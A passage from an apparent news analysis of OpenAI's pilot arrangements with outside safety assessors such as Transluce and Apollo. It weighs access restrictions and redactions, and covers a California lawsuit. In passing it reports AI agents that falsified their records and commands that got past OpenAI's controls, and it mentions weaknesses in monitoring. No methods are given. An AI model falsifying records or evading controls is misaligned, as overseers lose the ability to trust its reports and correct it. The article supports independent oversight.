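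Mother Jones also complained that OpenAI had given each assessor different terms. Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the complaint is reasonable. If Transluce can list refused requests and another assessor cannot, a reader has to know both contracts to compare their reports. Transluce plans to describe its conditions using a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would make comparison easier if the other assessors did the same.

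thezvi noticed another gap, which is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He was still glad that the assessments were happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them, and thought the assessors were good choices.

### The case for restrictions

OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

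Starting with a small pilot is sensible in itself. An assessor with an employee's access would learn secrets very useful to a competitor, and could leak them by accident or on purpose. A company can usually sue or dismiss an employee who leaks, but it has less power over a nonprofit whose staff also work with its rivals. The companies are also seeking enormous valuations, and investors would not want them to lose their main advantages.

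Security justifies some redactions better than commercial interests do. A report that explained how the July agents falsified their records, or which commands got past OpenAI's controls, might help an attacker. It might also teach a future model the same methods. Anthropic had a similar fear when it left the weaknesses of its monitoring out of its August risk report. Assessors could describe the kind of weakness, give the company the details, and publish those details once it has fixed the problem. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include similar responsible disclosure periods.

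These reasons support limiting what an assessor publishes much more than limiting what it sees. A trade secret can stay secret if assessors read it under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI removes it from the report. It is harder to see why OpenAI must choose every interviewee to protect its secrets. Leaks become more likely as more people see more confidential material, but six Apollo staff admitted to OpenAI's offices add little to the number of people who already know its secrets.

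### Developments since November

Outsiders may soon learn more through the courts. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate certain questions, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but it can also keep them sealed, and a case may take years.

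Anthropic does not seem to have published Faculty's terms. In early December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development, in which he proposed five elements for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the scope of Apollo's pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale doubted that Apollo could reach a definite result with so little access. OpenAI may describe the agreement differently.

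Apollo could make this complaint publicly because its agreement lets it describe the limits of its work. If its first report finds no sign that training encouraged models to undermine their safeguards, readers will know to ask how much of the training Apollo saw.
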